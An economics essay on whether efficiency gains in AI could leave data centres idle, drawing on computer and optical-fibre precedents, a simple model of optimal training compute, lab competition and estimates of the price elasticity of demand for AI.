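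The loss may also fall on the company renting the data centre rather than its owner. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI needed less compute, it would still owe the rent, and the owner would lose money only if OpenAI could not pay.

Of the four assumptions, only the one about timing is strictly necessary for data centres to be stranded, and only in the sense that income must fall short before operators recover the cost of their chips. That could happen even if the capability target moves, tasks multiply and old chips are put to other uses, as long as all of this together brings in too little income. A fixed target is one possible cause of the shortfall, but weak finances, a price war or overbuilding could also cause it.

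Data centres would sit idle only if their builders had also misjudged demand. Methods have been improving for more than a decade, and a company that expected compute per task to fall threefold could have allowed for that when it ordered its chips. It would have too many only if efficiency improved more than it forecast or customers used less than it forecast. In the spring of 2026, builders seem to have underestimated demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that developers were complaining of usage limits, and Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at busy hours. When customers want 150 units of work from chips that can do 100, a 1.5-fold efficiency gain lets the chips meet that demand and leaves none idle.

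### Computers after 2000

Computers are the best precedent for a market that stops outgrowing the economy even though its product keeps getting cheaper. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6 per cent by early 2025.

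Computing got cheaper both before and after 2000, so the fall in price cannot by itself explain why spending on it first rose and then declined as a share of the economy. Barnett argues that people gradually bought most of the machines they had a use for. A first mobile phone was worth a lot and a smartphone was worth more, but a second smartphone adds little, because a person can use only one at a time. He thinks AI could follow the same path. Once nearly everyone has a good language model for routine tasks, halving the compute it needs would mostly reduce the total compute used.

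The comparison supports the fixed-target view on one important point. In the four decades before 2000, spending on computing rose as computing got cheaper, but that trend did not continue. Spending on AI chips has also risen over the past decade as methods improved, and that trend may not continue either.

The fall in computer spending as a share of GDP is weak evidence that machines will sit idle, because spending can rise while its share falls. Barnett notes that computer spending kept growing modestly in absolute terms. Because prices were dropping so fast, buyers must have been getting far more computation every year. Demand for computing never shrank, although companies that had planned for the growth rates of the 1990s were in trouble.

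The limit on demand for phones may also not apply to AI agents, because someone who can use only one phone at a time can leave twenty agents working overnight. Barnett supposes that AI could eventually replace human workers in general. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, so if businesses moved that money to AI, the share of GDP spent on computing hardware could rise about a hundredfold from 0.6 per cent. This is an upper bound for a world in which AI can do every job, so it is a poor guide to the next few years.

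Epoch AI expects the world's annual investment in AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1 per cent of world output. Investment in computers peaked at roughly that share around 2000, though the comparison is inexact because the AI figure is worldwide and includes buildings. AI's share could keep rising past 1 per cent, as Barnett expects, or it could be near its peak.

### Optical fibre around 2000

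Optical fibre is a closer parallel for stranded investment. Between 1996 and 2001, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre. In the same years, engineers introduced dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM), which sends many colours of light down one fibre at once, each carrying its own data. Fibre already in the ground could then carry much more data. Divergent Compute's newsletter article *Jevons or DWDM?* puts the increase in capacity at ten- to a hundredfold and the debt-financed construction at half a trillion dollars. It cites no source for either figure, so both are best treated as rough estimates.

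Internet traffic kept growing through the crash that followed, according to Divergent Compute. The industry collapsed because it earned too little on that traffic to repay what it had borrowed. If traffic doubles while the price of carrying each unit of data falls to a tenth, revenue drops by 80 per cent. Fibre owners could therefore go bankrupt while use rose every year, and data centre owners could still do the same when AI companies report rising use.

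AI most resembles fibre in that efficiency gains also apply to equipment already bought. A smaller model or a better way of serving it raises the output of chips that a company bought last year, much as multiplexing raised the capacity of fibre already laid. In both cases the owners committed the money before they knew how much work each unit could do.

The first big difference between AI and fibre is what an owner can do with an efficiency gain. Multiplexing let fibre carry more data, but it couldn't make an email more useful to its recipient. A lab can use a more efficient training method to produce a better model and charge for the improvement. If customers won't pay for a better model, AI looks a lot like fibre.

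Chips also lose their importance quickly. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after they come out. Fibre can stay useful for decades. An oversupply of chips would therefore clear sooner if companies stopped buying, but owners would have less time to wait for demand to recover. The fibre industry, which left much of its new fibre unlit, had no shortage like the one in 2026.

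Divergent Compute argues that AI will avoid repeating the fibre crash only if AI revenue grows faster than the capacity a dollar buys. That condition is too strict. If a company spends $10 billion a year on chips and each dollar comes to buy ten times as much capacity, its costs haven't changed, so the revenue that used to cover them still does. Its revenue would need to grow tenfold only if its spending did too.

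### When a cheaper model is good enough

Plenty of useful work doesn't need the best model. In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026), Benjamin Dichter describes a project to measure how often scientists reuse datasets from a public neuroscience archive. A model has to read about 10,000 papers and decide whether each one used the archive's data. In August 2026 a full pass cost a little over $100 with a model as capable as the best ones of that spring. In March the same work would have cost several thousand dollars, and Dichter could have afforded only a sample.

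The example supports both sides. The lower price increased demand for computing power because it made reading all the papers affordable. But there are only about 10,000 of them. If the price fell to $10, Dichter would have little reason to have them all read ten times, so the project would use less compute. A better model would help only if the current one made mistakes that mattered. Archives of contracts and long online discussions, two other uses on Dichter's list, have similar limits, although there are a great many archives.

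Dichter is himself a customer in both markets. For reading papers, he looks for a cheap model that is good enough. For writing software with agents, he has chosen models almost entirely on capability, even though he knows that much cheaper ones do reasonably well. In his view, more capable top models make new kinds of tasks possible, while cheaper good-enough models increase the volume of use.

By May 2026, cheaper models were close behind the best ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August and eight points behind the newer GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's. Anyone who found GPT-5 good enough could have switched to Kimi K2.6 and saved most of the bill. Some probably did, since Epoch AI thinks demand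 for open-weight models may be surging. But demand for frontier models also grew explosively in the same months, especially for coding and other agentic work. Under the fixed-target view, demand should have shifted from frontier models to cheaper ones, but demand for both seems to have grown.

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how the world's AI work divides between large and small models. Quilici and colleagues' finding that agentic jobs dominate traffic is only partial evidence, because cheap models can run agents too. They also report that business spending on OpenAI's agentic products overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. This fits the idea that the most valuable new uses are the demanding ones, though it covers only one company.

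Even a good count of tokens could mislead readers about the demand for compute. Suppose small models write 90 per cent of all tokens, and a large model writes the other 10 per cent but needs ten times as much compute for each token. The large model then accounts for slightly more than half of the compute. Most users could therefore settle on cheap models without leaving the data centres idle, as long as a minority kept buying the expensive ones.

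Epoch AI expects ordinary users to move to smaller models while companies reserve the largest for work such as coding, where access to the latest capabilities justifies a high price. In this forecast, users move because demand exceeds the supply of chips and pushes up the price of large models, so the compute they give up goes to someone who will pay more for it. The good-enough argument, which assumes a fixed capability target, also has users moving to smaller models, but because a better model would offer them nothing more. In that case, no other customer would want the compute they gave up.

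So far, the standard for a good enough model has also risen. Kimi K2.6, a cheap model in May 2026, would have been near the frontier nine months earlier, and Epoch expects small models to keep catching up. Ordinary users who never ask for a frontier model may therefore still end up using a model that only a frontier lab could have trained a year earlier.

It is harder to judge whether new uses will keep appearing at the top. Barnett accepts that computing also found new uses after 2000. They kept the industry growing, but they did not come fast enough, or matter enough economically, to raise its share of GDP. Coding agents, one large new use for AI, arrived within about three years of ChatGPT. If nothing of similar size follows, coding will get cheaper like every other task, and once companies have all the software they want, the share of chips in use, Nc/(eK), will fall as it does for any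 fixed list of jobs.

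## How returns to capability set the size of a training run

As long as customers will pay more for a better model, a lab has to decide how much compute to use to train it. Every efficiency gain changes that tradeoff, because the same compute can then produce a more capable model.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at many tasks as developers train them with more compute. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent, and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. The second 20 percentage points therefore cost an extra $9 million, and the third an extra $90 million. He thinks labs will pay anyway, because a tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between undergraduate and PhD-level skill.

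Efficiency gains shift this curve. With a "compute multiplier" of 2, solving 60 per cent of the tasks costs $50 million instead of $100 million. According to Amodei, frontier labs often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10. Small multipliers compound, so four of 1.2 together give slightly more than 2. In January 2025 he guessed that the curve was shifting about fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab with a fixed budget on his example curve would solve about 12 percentage points more of the tasks each year.

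He thinks people go wrong by picturing AI as a single product of constant quality that gets cheaper. He expected American labs to apply DeepSeek's methods to the multi-billion-dollar training runs they were already planning, and to get better models for the same money. He also didn't see DeepSeek's low cost as a reason to revise those plans. Costs were falling about fourfold a year, and he put DeepSeek-V3 about twofold behind the American models on the scaling curve, so it would have been normal for it to cost eight times less than American models developed a year earlier.

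Amodei says labs put all of each efficiency gain into better models, which would leave their training budgets unchanged, but he also says that gains typically lead them to spend more. Higher spending requires a more favourable market than unchanged spending does. He expected spending to keep growing until AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, which he thought would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

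### The best amount of compute

A simple model shows what each claim requires. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its main parameter.

A lab is about to train one model. C is the physical compute it uses, p is the price of a unit of compute, and e is the efficiency of its methods, so its effective compute is eC. V(eC) is what the finished model will earn over its life, after the cost of running it. The lab chooses C to maximise

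profit = V(eC) − pC

It should keep adding compute until one more unit earns only what it costs. One more unit of physical compute gives e more units of effective compute, each worth V′(eC), the marginal value. At the best C, therefore,

e × V′(eC) = p

Now suppose that marginal value falls at a steady proportional rate as effective compute grows:

V′(eC) = k × (eC)^(−γ)

Here k is the general level of demand for better models and γ (gamma) is how fast marginal value falls. If γ is 1, doubling effective compute halves the value of the next unit. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. Putting this into the condition above gives

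e × k × (eC)^(−γ) = p

(eC)^γ = ek/p

C = (k/p)^(1/γ) × e^((1−γ)/γ)

Efficiency appears only in the last factor, so the best C is proportional to e^((1−γ)/γ). After a tenfold efficiency gain, the lab's choices change as follows.

| γ | Physical compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 10-fold | rises 100-fold |
| 1 | unchanged | rises 10-fold |
| 2 | falls 3.2-fold | rises 3.2-fold |
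| very large | falls 10-fold | unchanged |

The price of compute doesn't change, so spending on training moves in line with physical compute. A very large γ gives the fixed-target view. Labs spend every gain on capability if γ equals 1, and their spending rises only if γ is below 1.

Suppose γ = 1 and every doubling of effective compute adds $69 million to what a model earns, which corresponds to k = $100 million. The best budget is then $100 million. Doubling it would cost another $100 million and bring in only $69 million more, while halving it would save $50 million but lose $69 million. If a new method doubles e, the lab gets one doubling free. The next doubling would still add $69 million and cost another $100 million, so the best budget is still $100 million. The lab would spend more only if the next doubling were worth more than the last.

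At γ = 2, the lab uses part of the gain to improve its model and part to cut its compute bill, which falls by about two thirds. Demand for training compute can therefore fall a long way even while labs keep building better models and customers keep paying for them, not only in the extreme case where labs aim for a fixed level of capability.

This is the rebound effect again, with the lab as the customer. A tenfold gain cuts the price of effective compute tenfold, and the lab's price elasticity of demand for it is 1/γ. Cheaper chips affect spending in the same way as better methods, but they affect the number of operations differently. If p falls tenfold and γ is 2, the lab buys 3.2 times as many operations while its spending falls by a factor of 3.2. In this model, cheaper chips never reduce the amount of computing used in training, although they can reduce what chipmakers earn from it.

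For real returns, γ need not be constant. It could stay below 1 for years and then jump when models become good enough for most paying work, much as the fixed-target view predicts.

### When money is the limit

Because of the financial limit that Amodei mentions, a lab that already wants to spend more than it can raise will behave as if γ were 1, whatever its true value.

Suppose the best budget for a training run is $400 million but the lab can raise only $100 million. If γ is 2, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the best budget to about $126 million. That is still more than the lab can raise, so it spends the full $100 million and all of the gain goes into capability. A second tenfold gain lowers the best budget to $40 million, and the lab cuts its spending to match. An observer who saw only the first gain would wrongly conclude that efficiency doesn't reduce this lab's demand for compute.

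With γ at 0.5, the first gain would raise the best budget to $4 billion. The lab would still spend $100 million unless investors, seeing the better prospects, gave it more. Whether a lab is short of money or chips, efficiency gains first reduce its unmet demand for compute, and its purchases fall only once that unmet demand is gone.

### From compute to capability to money

γ combines two relationships: how capability responds to effective compute, and how earnings respond to capability. In Amodei's example, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points. If each point is worth the same amount of money, each tenfold increase also adds the same amount to earnings, and γ is exactly 1. His claim that labs spend the whole gain on capability then follows from his own numbers.

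His claim that labs spend more holds only if each gain in capability is worth more than the last. For example, if each tenfold increase in effective compute doubled a model's earnings, γ would be 0.70, and a tenfold efficiency gain would raise physical compute 2.7-fold. If each tenfold increase instead added half as much to earnings as the one before, γ would be 1.30, and the same efficiency gain would reduce physical compute by 41 per cent.

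As a lab adds compute, its earnings approach a ceiling if γ is above 1 but grow without limit if γ is 1 or less. Earnings in Amodei's example must eventually reach a ceiling because, if the line stays straight, a $10 billion model solves 100 per cent of the tasks, and no one can sell a higher score on the same list.

### The case for shrinking returns

The prediction that "meek" models will approach the best ones comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). The researchers use a standard scaling law for "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text:

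L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the loss above 1.7. The next tenfold increase removes 30 per cent of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

They then compare two developers who each start with $1,000. Better chips and methods increase both developers' effective compute about 3.9-fold a year. One developer never spends more than $1,000 on a model. The other also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The gap in loss between their models widens for a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years, the leader is spending about $340 million on each model, and its advantage is less than half its peak.

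The evidence from real models is thin. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best available models with the best ones priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on a test of general knowledge had narrowed sharply. But the lower-priced models are cheap to run, not necessarily to train, and some may have been trained on the outputs of expensive models. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or even growing, and they called the result inconclusive.

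They also doubt that the argument covers newer kinds of training. The scaling law describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited number of skills. Reinforcement learning or training on model-generated data could teach skills missing from that text. In direct competition, a tiny difference in loss might also decide who wins.

### What customers pay for

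Customers don't pay for low loss itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that whether small developers catch up can depend on the measure used. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap can last forever unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute.

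Suppose two software engineers use the same coding agent. One checks its work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. The success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so better models matter less to this engineer as the rate approaches that limit. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish with tolerable reliability, and that length has no obvious limit.

Both engineers benefit from the same fall in errors. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, and any mistake ruins the job. It then has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. Halving the error rate raises that length to 138 steps, so one engineer sees half as many mistakes and the other can delegate jobs twice as long. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

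If errors are already rare and fall in proportion to (eC)^(−0.155), as the scaling law implies, then γ in the optimisation model depends on which measure earnings follow.

| What earnings are proportional to | γ | Physical compute after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a fixed task | 1.155 | falls 27% |
| Orders of magnitude of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) | 1 | unchanged |
| Longest job the model can finish | 0.845 | rises 53% |

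The same scaling law can therefore lead a lab to cut its training compute, leave it unchanged, or raise it, depending only on what customers value. Any change is much smaller than the cut a fixed capability target would produce. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a lab with a fixed target would cut its compute by 90 per cent, but even a lab whose customers pay only for success on a fixed task would cut it by about a quarter. However, the exponent of 0.155 comes from predicting text, and the right figure for long tasks could be higher, which would make both the fall and the rise larger.

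In chess, some customers no longer benefit from more capable AI. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. A stronger engine therefore adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat human players. Engines can keep improving against one another, but only people who need the best engine benefit.

### The index that keeps rising

Frontier models show no sign yet of levelling off on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

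Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. This fits Amodei's claim that labs were spending so little on reinforcement learning in early 2025 that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. A new kind of training brings large gains at first, so returns to compute can improve for a while even as the older kind yields less.

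A straight line over time is compatible with shrinking returns, because effective compute was growing exponentially over the same years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If the physical compute in the largest training runs also grew fivefold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for 2010 to 2022, then effective compute grew 30-fold a year, and each additional gain of about 9.5 points required ten times as much effective compute.

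On those assumptions, if a lab used all its efficiency gains to increase capability but kept its physical compute constant, its models would improve by about 7 points a year, half the recent rate. To maintain 14 points a year, labs would have to keep multiplying their physical compute by five every year or find efficiency gains faster.

Neither the index nor the argument for shrinking returns includes revenue, so both leave γ unknown. The next 10 points could be worth very little if most customers already have what they need, or a great deal if they let a model take over a whole job instead of helping with it. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric of AI capabilities". Their analysis assumes that frontier labs will keep increasing their compute exponentially, but they say this can last only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

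### Keeping up with rivals

So far the lab has had no competitors. With competitors, its earnings depend on how its model compares with theirs, and it may need a better model just to keep its customers.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly sales on OpenRouter to follow each version of a model from soon after its launch. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can switch between nearly all the major models by changing one line of code. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and about 96 per cent within a year, even though its abilities had not changed and its price rarely had. Newer models from rival labs took roughly four fifths of the lost share, and the lab's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the estimation method.

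Zhang and colleagues also estimated that, at a given price, a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times the other's share. The same advantage multiplies a model's share about 21-fold in programming, which accounts for half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, but only 1.7-fold in trivia, where most models are presumably good enough. They estimated that a leading developer would lose about 87 per cent of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models while its rivals continued.

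This pressure can make labs put all their gains into capability even if customers' total spending never rises. Suppose two equal labs split a market worth $1 billion after running costs, and a lab with ten times its rival's effective compute would earn 2.5 times as much as the rival. When the two are level, a lab that raises its effective compute by 1 per cent earns another $1 million. That increase costs 1 per cent of its training budget, so the lab stops adding compute when the budget reaches $100 million.

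If both labs get the same tenfold efficiency gain, they remain level. Spending 1 per cent more still wins a lab $1 million, so each still spends $100 million. Together they could save $180 million by cutting their budgets to $10 million each, without changing how they split the market. But if one lab cut its budget alone, its earnings would drop from $500 million to about $285 million, a loss of $215 million to save $90 million.

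Developers would also find it hard to keep an agreement to save, because open-weight models would continue to improve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every proprietary developer stopped improving its models, each would lose about 41 per cent of its share in a year to alternatives outside the group.

Competition is therefore one reason labs might put all gains into capability, as Amodei claims, even if the AI market doesn't grow. Budgets in this example rise only if the market grows or customers become more sensitive to differences between models. The result also depends on customers caring which model is better. If all the models were good enough for them, a lab with ten times the compute would earn no more than its rival, and neither would have a reason to train another model.

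The OpenRouter results probably overstate the pressure on the industry as a whole, because buyers there are unusually free to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts and tested systems are likely to move more slowly. The role of capability is also less certain than the loss of share. Across 12 uses, Zhang and colleagues' formula predicted the speed of decline well on average, although it failed for translation, where frontier models lost no share. But for individual releases, an incumbent's loss over the next eight weeks had no relation to how capable the new rival was. They attribute this to frequent releases, which mix the effects of several rivals in any eight-week period. That is plausible, but their estimate of how much capability matters therefore rests mainly on comparing which models buyers choose, and less on what happens when a better one arrives.

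### How long a lead lasts

Competition also gives labs less time to recoup the cost of a better model, which gives them a reason to train smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release clearly improved a developer's position relative to the leading labs, the gain shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

Revenue from a single version disappears much faster. In a market that wasn't growing, a typical frontier version's lifetime revenue would equal only about five months of revenue at the rate it reached just after launch. To recover its development cost with a profit margin of 60 per cent before training costs, it would need annual revenue just after launch of about 4.2 times that cost. If the market grew as fast as OpenRouter's did, 1.4 times would be enough, because the version would have a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total.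 On OpenRouter, the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than it had soon after launch.

A training run also remains useful to a lab after the resulting version has lost its customers, because the data, methods and base model go into later versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this inherited advantage loses about 40 to 50 per cent of its value in a year, while the version itself loses 96 per cent. A lab that judged each run only by the revenue of the model it released would therefore spend too little on training.

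In the optimisation model, faster imitation lowers k, the general value of effective compute. If leads lasting half as long halves k, the optimal training compute, C, falls by half when γ is 1 and by three quarters when γ is 0.5. This matters most for efficiency gains that also make copying easier, as distillation does. At γ = 1, a tenfold gain that also halved k would cut training compute by half, whereas an ordinary tenfold gain would leave it unchanged. At γ = 0.5, training compute would rise 2.5-fold instead of tenfold.

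It is unclear how quickly followers are catching up. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one fell by about half between early 2024 and spring 2026, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Epoch AI's scores show no such trend. The open-weight Mixtral 8x7B was about 8 points behind GPT-4 in December 2023, and DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, but Kimi K2.6 was again about 8 points behind GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Each of these scores is uncertain by several points. Open-weight developers are also a poor test of the argument about meek models, because that argument concerns developers whose budgets never grow.

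A rival's progress can discourage a lab as well as push it to respond. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a more capable rival lowers the value of a small improvement to a lab's own version unless that version holds more than about 68 per cent of the market, and no version in their data did. If three equal developers held 27 per cent each, one that moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead would rise to 46 per cent, and one that fell 0.3 behind would drop to 14 per cent. In their simulation of what each would then invest, the leader kept pace with the frontier and the laggard spent almost nothing. If real labs behave this way, a lab that keeps an efficiency gain secret could increase its own training budget and lead weaker rivals to give up frontier training, so the industry's total spending on training could rise or fall.

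## Whether use grows enough to absorb cheaper AI

Data centres can stay full even if labs never train a larger model, as long as people's use of AI grows faster than the compute per task falls. It is uncertain whether use will grow that fast, because the available estimates mostly describe how customers react to price differences over days or weeks, and chip owners need to know what they will do over years.

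### How much use has to grow

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for each task by a factor of e, the price of a task falls by the same factor, and the price elasticity of demand is ε. Customers then buy e^ε times as many tasks, using e^(ε−1) times as much compute in total.

An elasticity of one creates enough work to keep the existing chips busy, but not any new ones. If efficiency triples and capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, the number of tasks must grow 7.8-fold to keep all the chips busy. That requires an elasticity of about 1.9 if the threefold price cut is the only source of new work. If chips also get a third cheaper per operation, the price of a task falls about 4.5-fold, and an elasticity of about 1.4 is enough. Better models, or more businesses learning to use them, would lower the required elasticity further.

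A lower price can attract new customers, lead existing ones to run more tasks, and make more elaborate tasks worth running. Suppose the price halves, 20 per cent more customers sign up, the average customer runs 30 per cent more tasks, and each task uses 50 per cent more tokens because the model now checks its own work. Total token use rises 2.34-fold, an elasticity of about 1.2. A researcher who counted only existing customers' tasks would see just the 30 per cent rise and report an elasticity of about 0.4.

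*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on companies that use AI to make assessments, gives the example of a firm that judges each proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. If each assessment takes a tenth of the compute it used to, the firm makes almost seven times as many assessments per proposal but uses a third less compute on them. It would have to assess 50% more proposals to use as much compute as before.

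### Whether AI can replace labour

In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett proposes replacing the Jevons analogy with a test of whether AI can substitute for other things businesses pay for, above all labour.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs for each one per cent change in their relative price. Suppose a company spends $2 on AI for every $100 it spends on wages, and AI becomes half as expensive. If σ is 1.5, the company replaces so much labour with AI that its AI spending rises to $2.83 per $100 of wages. If σ is 0.5, AI spending falls to $1.41. Economists call AI a gross substitute for labour in the first case and a gross complement in the second.

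A standard formula connects σ to the price elasticity of demand for AI. Let s be AI's share of the cost of a finished product and η the elasticity of demand for that product. If companies are competitive, their costs rise in proportion to output, and the prices of other inputs don't change, then

ε = (1 − s)σ + sη

The first term covers AI replacing other inputs, and the second covers extra sales of the product as it gets cheaper. The results below use an s of 10 per cent and an η of 2.

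| σ | Elasticity of demand for AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.55 |

σ matters much more than η because AI is a small part of most companies' costs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) reports that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. It estimates the 2026 total at roughly $280 billion, about 1.5 per cent of what American workers earn.

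The value of σ can also change over time. Barnett interprets the history of computer spending as evidence that computing was a gross substitute for other goods until about 2000 and has been a gross complement since. AI could make the same shift from substitute to complement if it stops taking over new kinds of work.

His upper bound, a hundredfold rise in hardware's share of GDP if AI took over the whole wage bill, comes from the same reasoning. That limit is distant. If firms' AI spending kept growing by half every year and wages stood still, it would take about ten years to match the wage bill. The limit would also rise with the economy, and Barnett has argued that automating remote work alone would more than double GDP.

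Spending on AI could stop well short of what businesses now pay for the same work. Suppose AI can do a $60,000 job with $6,000 of compute, and competition between sellers pushes the price down to that cost. Businesses will spend the full $60,000 on AI only if they want ten times as much of the work. They might for some jobs, such as testing software, but a company that needs its accounts done once a year would keep the savings.

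### What the estimates say

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses sales on OpenRouter, where several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Differences in the model's abilities therefore can't explain why one host sells more of it than another. The data cover 32,539 cases, each one host's sales of one model on one day, and the analysis adjusts for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts.

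A simple comparison across all models gave a price elasticity of 0.55. That figure is too low, because better models cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also adjusts for each host's usual popularity and for daily changes in demand for each model, is 1.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

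Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against the Jevons paradox, even though an elasticity just above one appears to support it. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, so its own sales rise by more than total sales. For example, suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens a day, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. Its sales rise to 111, while the other's fall to 92. The elasticity is about 1.1 for the first host but only about 0.3 for the two together, because total sales rise 1.5 per cent after a 5 per cent fall in the average price. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since it can send requests to cheaper hosts automatically.

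In their study of OpenRouter sales, Zhang and colleagues estimated a lower elasticity across different models, about 0.7 for the typical version. They have doubts about this figure because a seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price and selling fewer tokens, so a seller maximising profit would already have done so. The estimate would be too low if expensive models had advantages missing from the data.

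Cloud computing has a longer record. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining, Hull and Sattath (2026) collected three estimates of the elasticity of demand for rented computers. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya found 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. Jin, Peng and Wang found averages between 0.629 and 0.942 across groups of virtual machines (rented shares of a computer), with only one category of large customer slightly above one. Brand and colleagues found about 0.5.

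| Market | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| One host's sales of an open-weight AI model | 1.11 |
| One version of an AI model | about 0.7 |
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Virtual machines, by group | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| Cloud computing, Brand and colleagues | about 0.5 |

Hull and Sattath point out that the two recent cloud studies cover only virtual machines. If the studies' results applied to AI, a threefold efficiency gain would cut total compute by 6 to 42 per cent. The drop in estimated demand elasticity from 1.2 to below one might mean that the cloud market has matured, as Barnett's account of computing suggests, or it might equally come from differences in method between the studies.

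### Years instead of days

All of these figures could understate long-run growth in use. Demirer and colleagues measured reactions to daily price differences between hosts, but a firm can take months to decide whether to use AI at all, and longer to build a product on it. The sales data also omit businesses that would start using AI at half today's price but don't use it yet. For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility of a Jevons effect over longer periods.

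They also looked at how new models affected use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, replaced use of the previous Claude almost one for one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month that was not at the frontier, seemed to add to total use without displacing other models. The comparison suggests that a cheap model can bring in new work, although other events in those weeks could have affected the figures.

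How quickly use responds to lower prices matters a great deal to chip owners. Suppose ε is 0.5 in the first year and eventually reaches 1.5. If compute per task and price both halve, total compute first falls by 29 per cent, then later rises to 41 per cent above its starting level. An owner with large debts could go bankrupt before the recovery.

Predicting the effect of a very large price cut from today's elasticity can also err in the other direction. Hull and Sattath illustrate their argument with a straight-line demand curve, Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), where P is the price and Q is the quantity people buy. If compute per task falls in step with the price, applying this curve to AI tasks gives these results.

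| Price | Tasks bought | Total compute | Elasticity at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1/10 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

On this line, people would take only four tasks even if they were free. Efficiency gains increase total compute at first, but once the price has fallen by two thirds, compute is back at its original level, and further gains reduce it below that. An analyst who measured an elasticity of 3 at the starting price would wrongly expect every gain to increase compute. Nobody knows the shape of the real demand curve for AI, but Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that speed, even a high elasticity today is weak evidence of what demand will be like in two years.

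### Why a boom doesn't reveal the elasticity

Comparing the growth in use with the fall in price can't replace these estimates, because lower prices didn't cause all of the growth. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points to the rapid growth in demand that followed cheaper tokens, and asserts that every tenfold cut in cost expands the market more than tenfold. That would put the elasticity above one. But demand also grew because models improved, companies built products around them and people learned what they could do, and some of that growth would have happened without a price cut.

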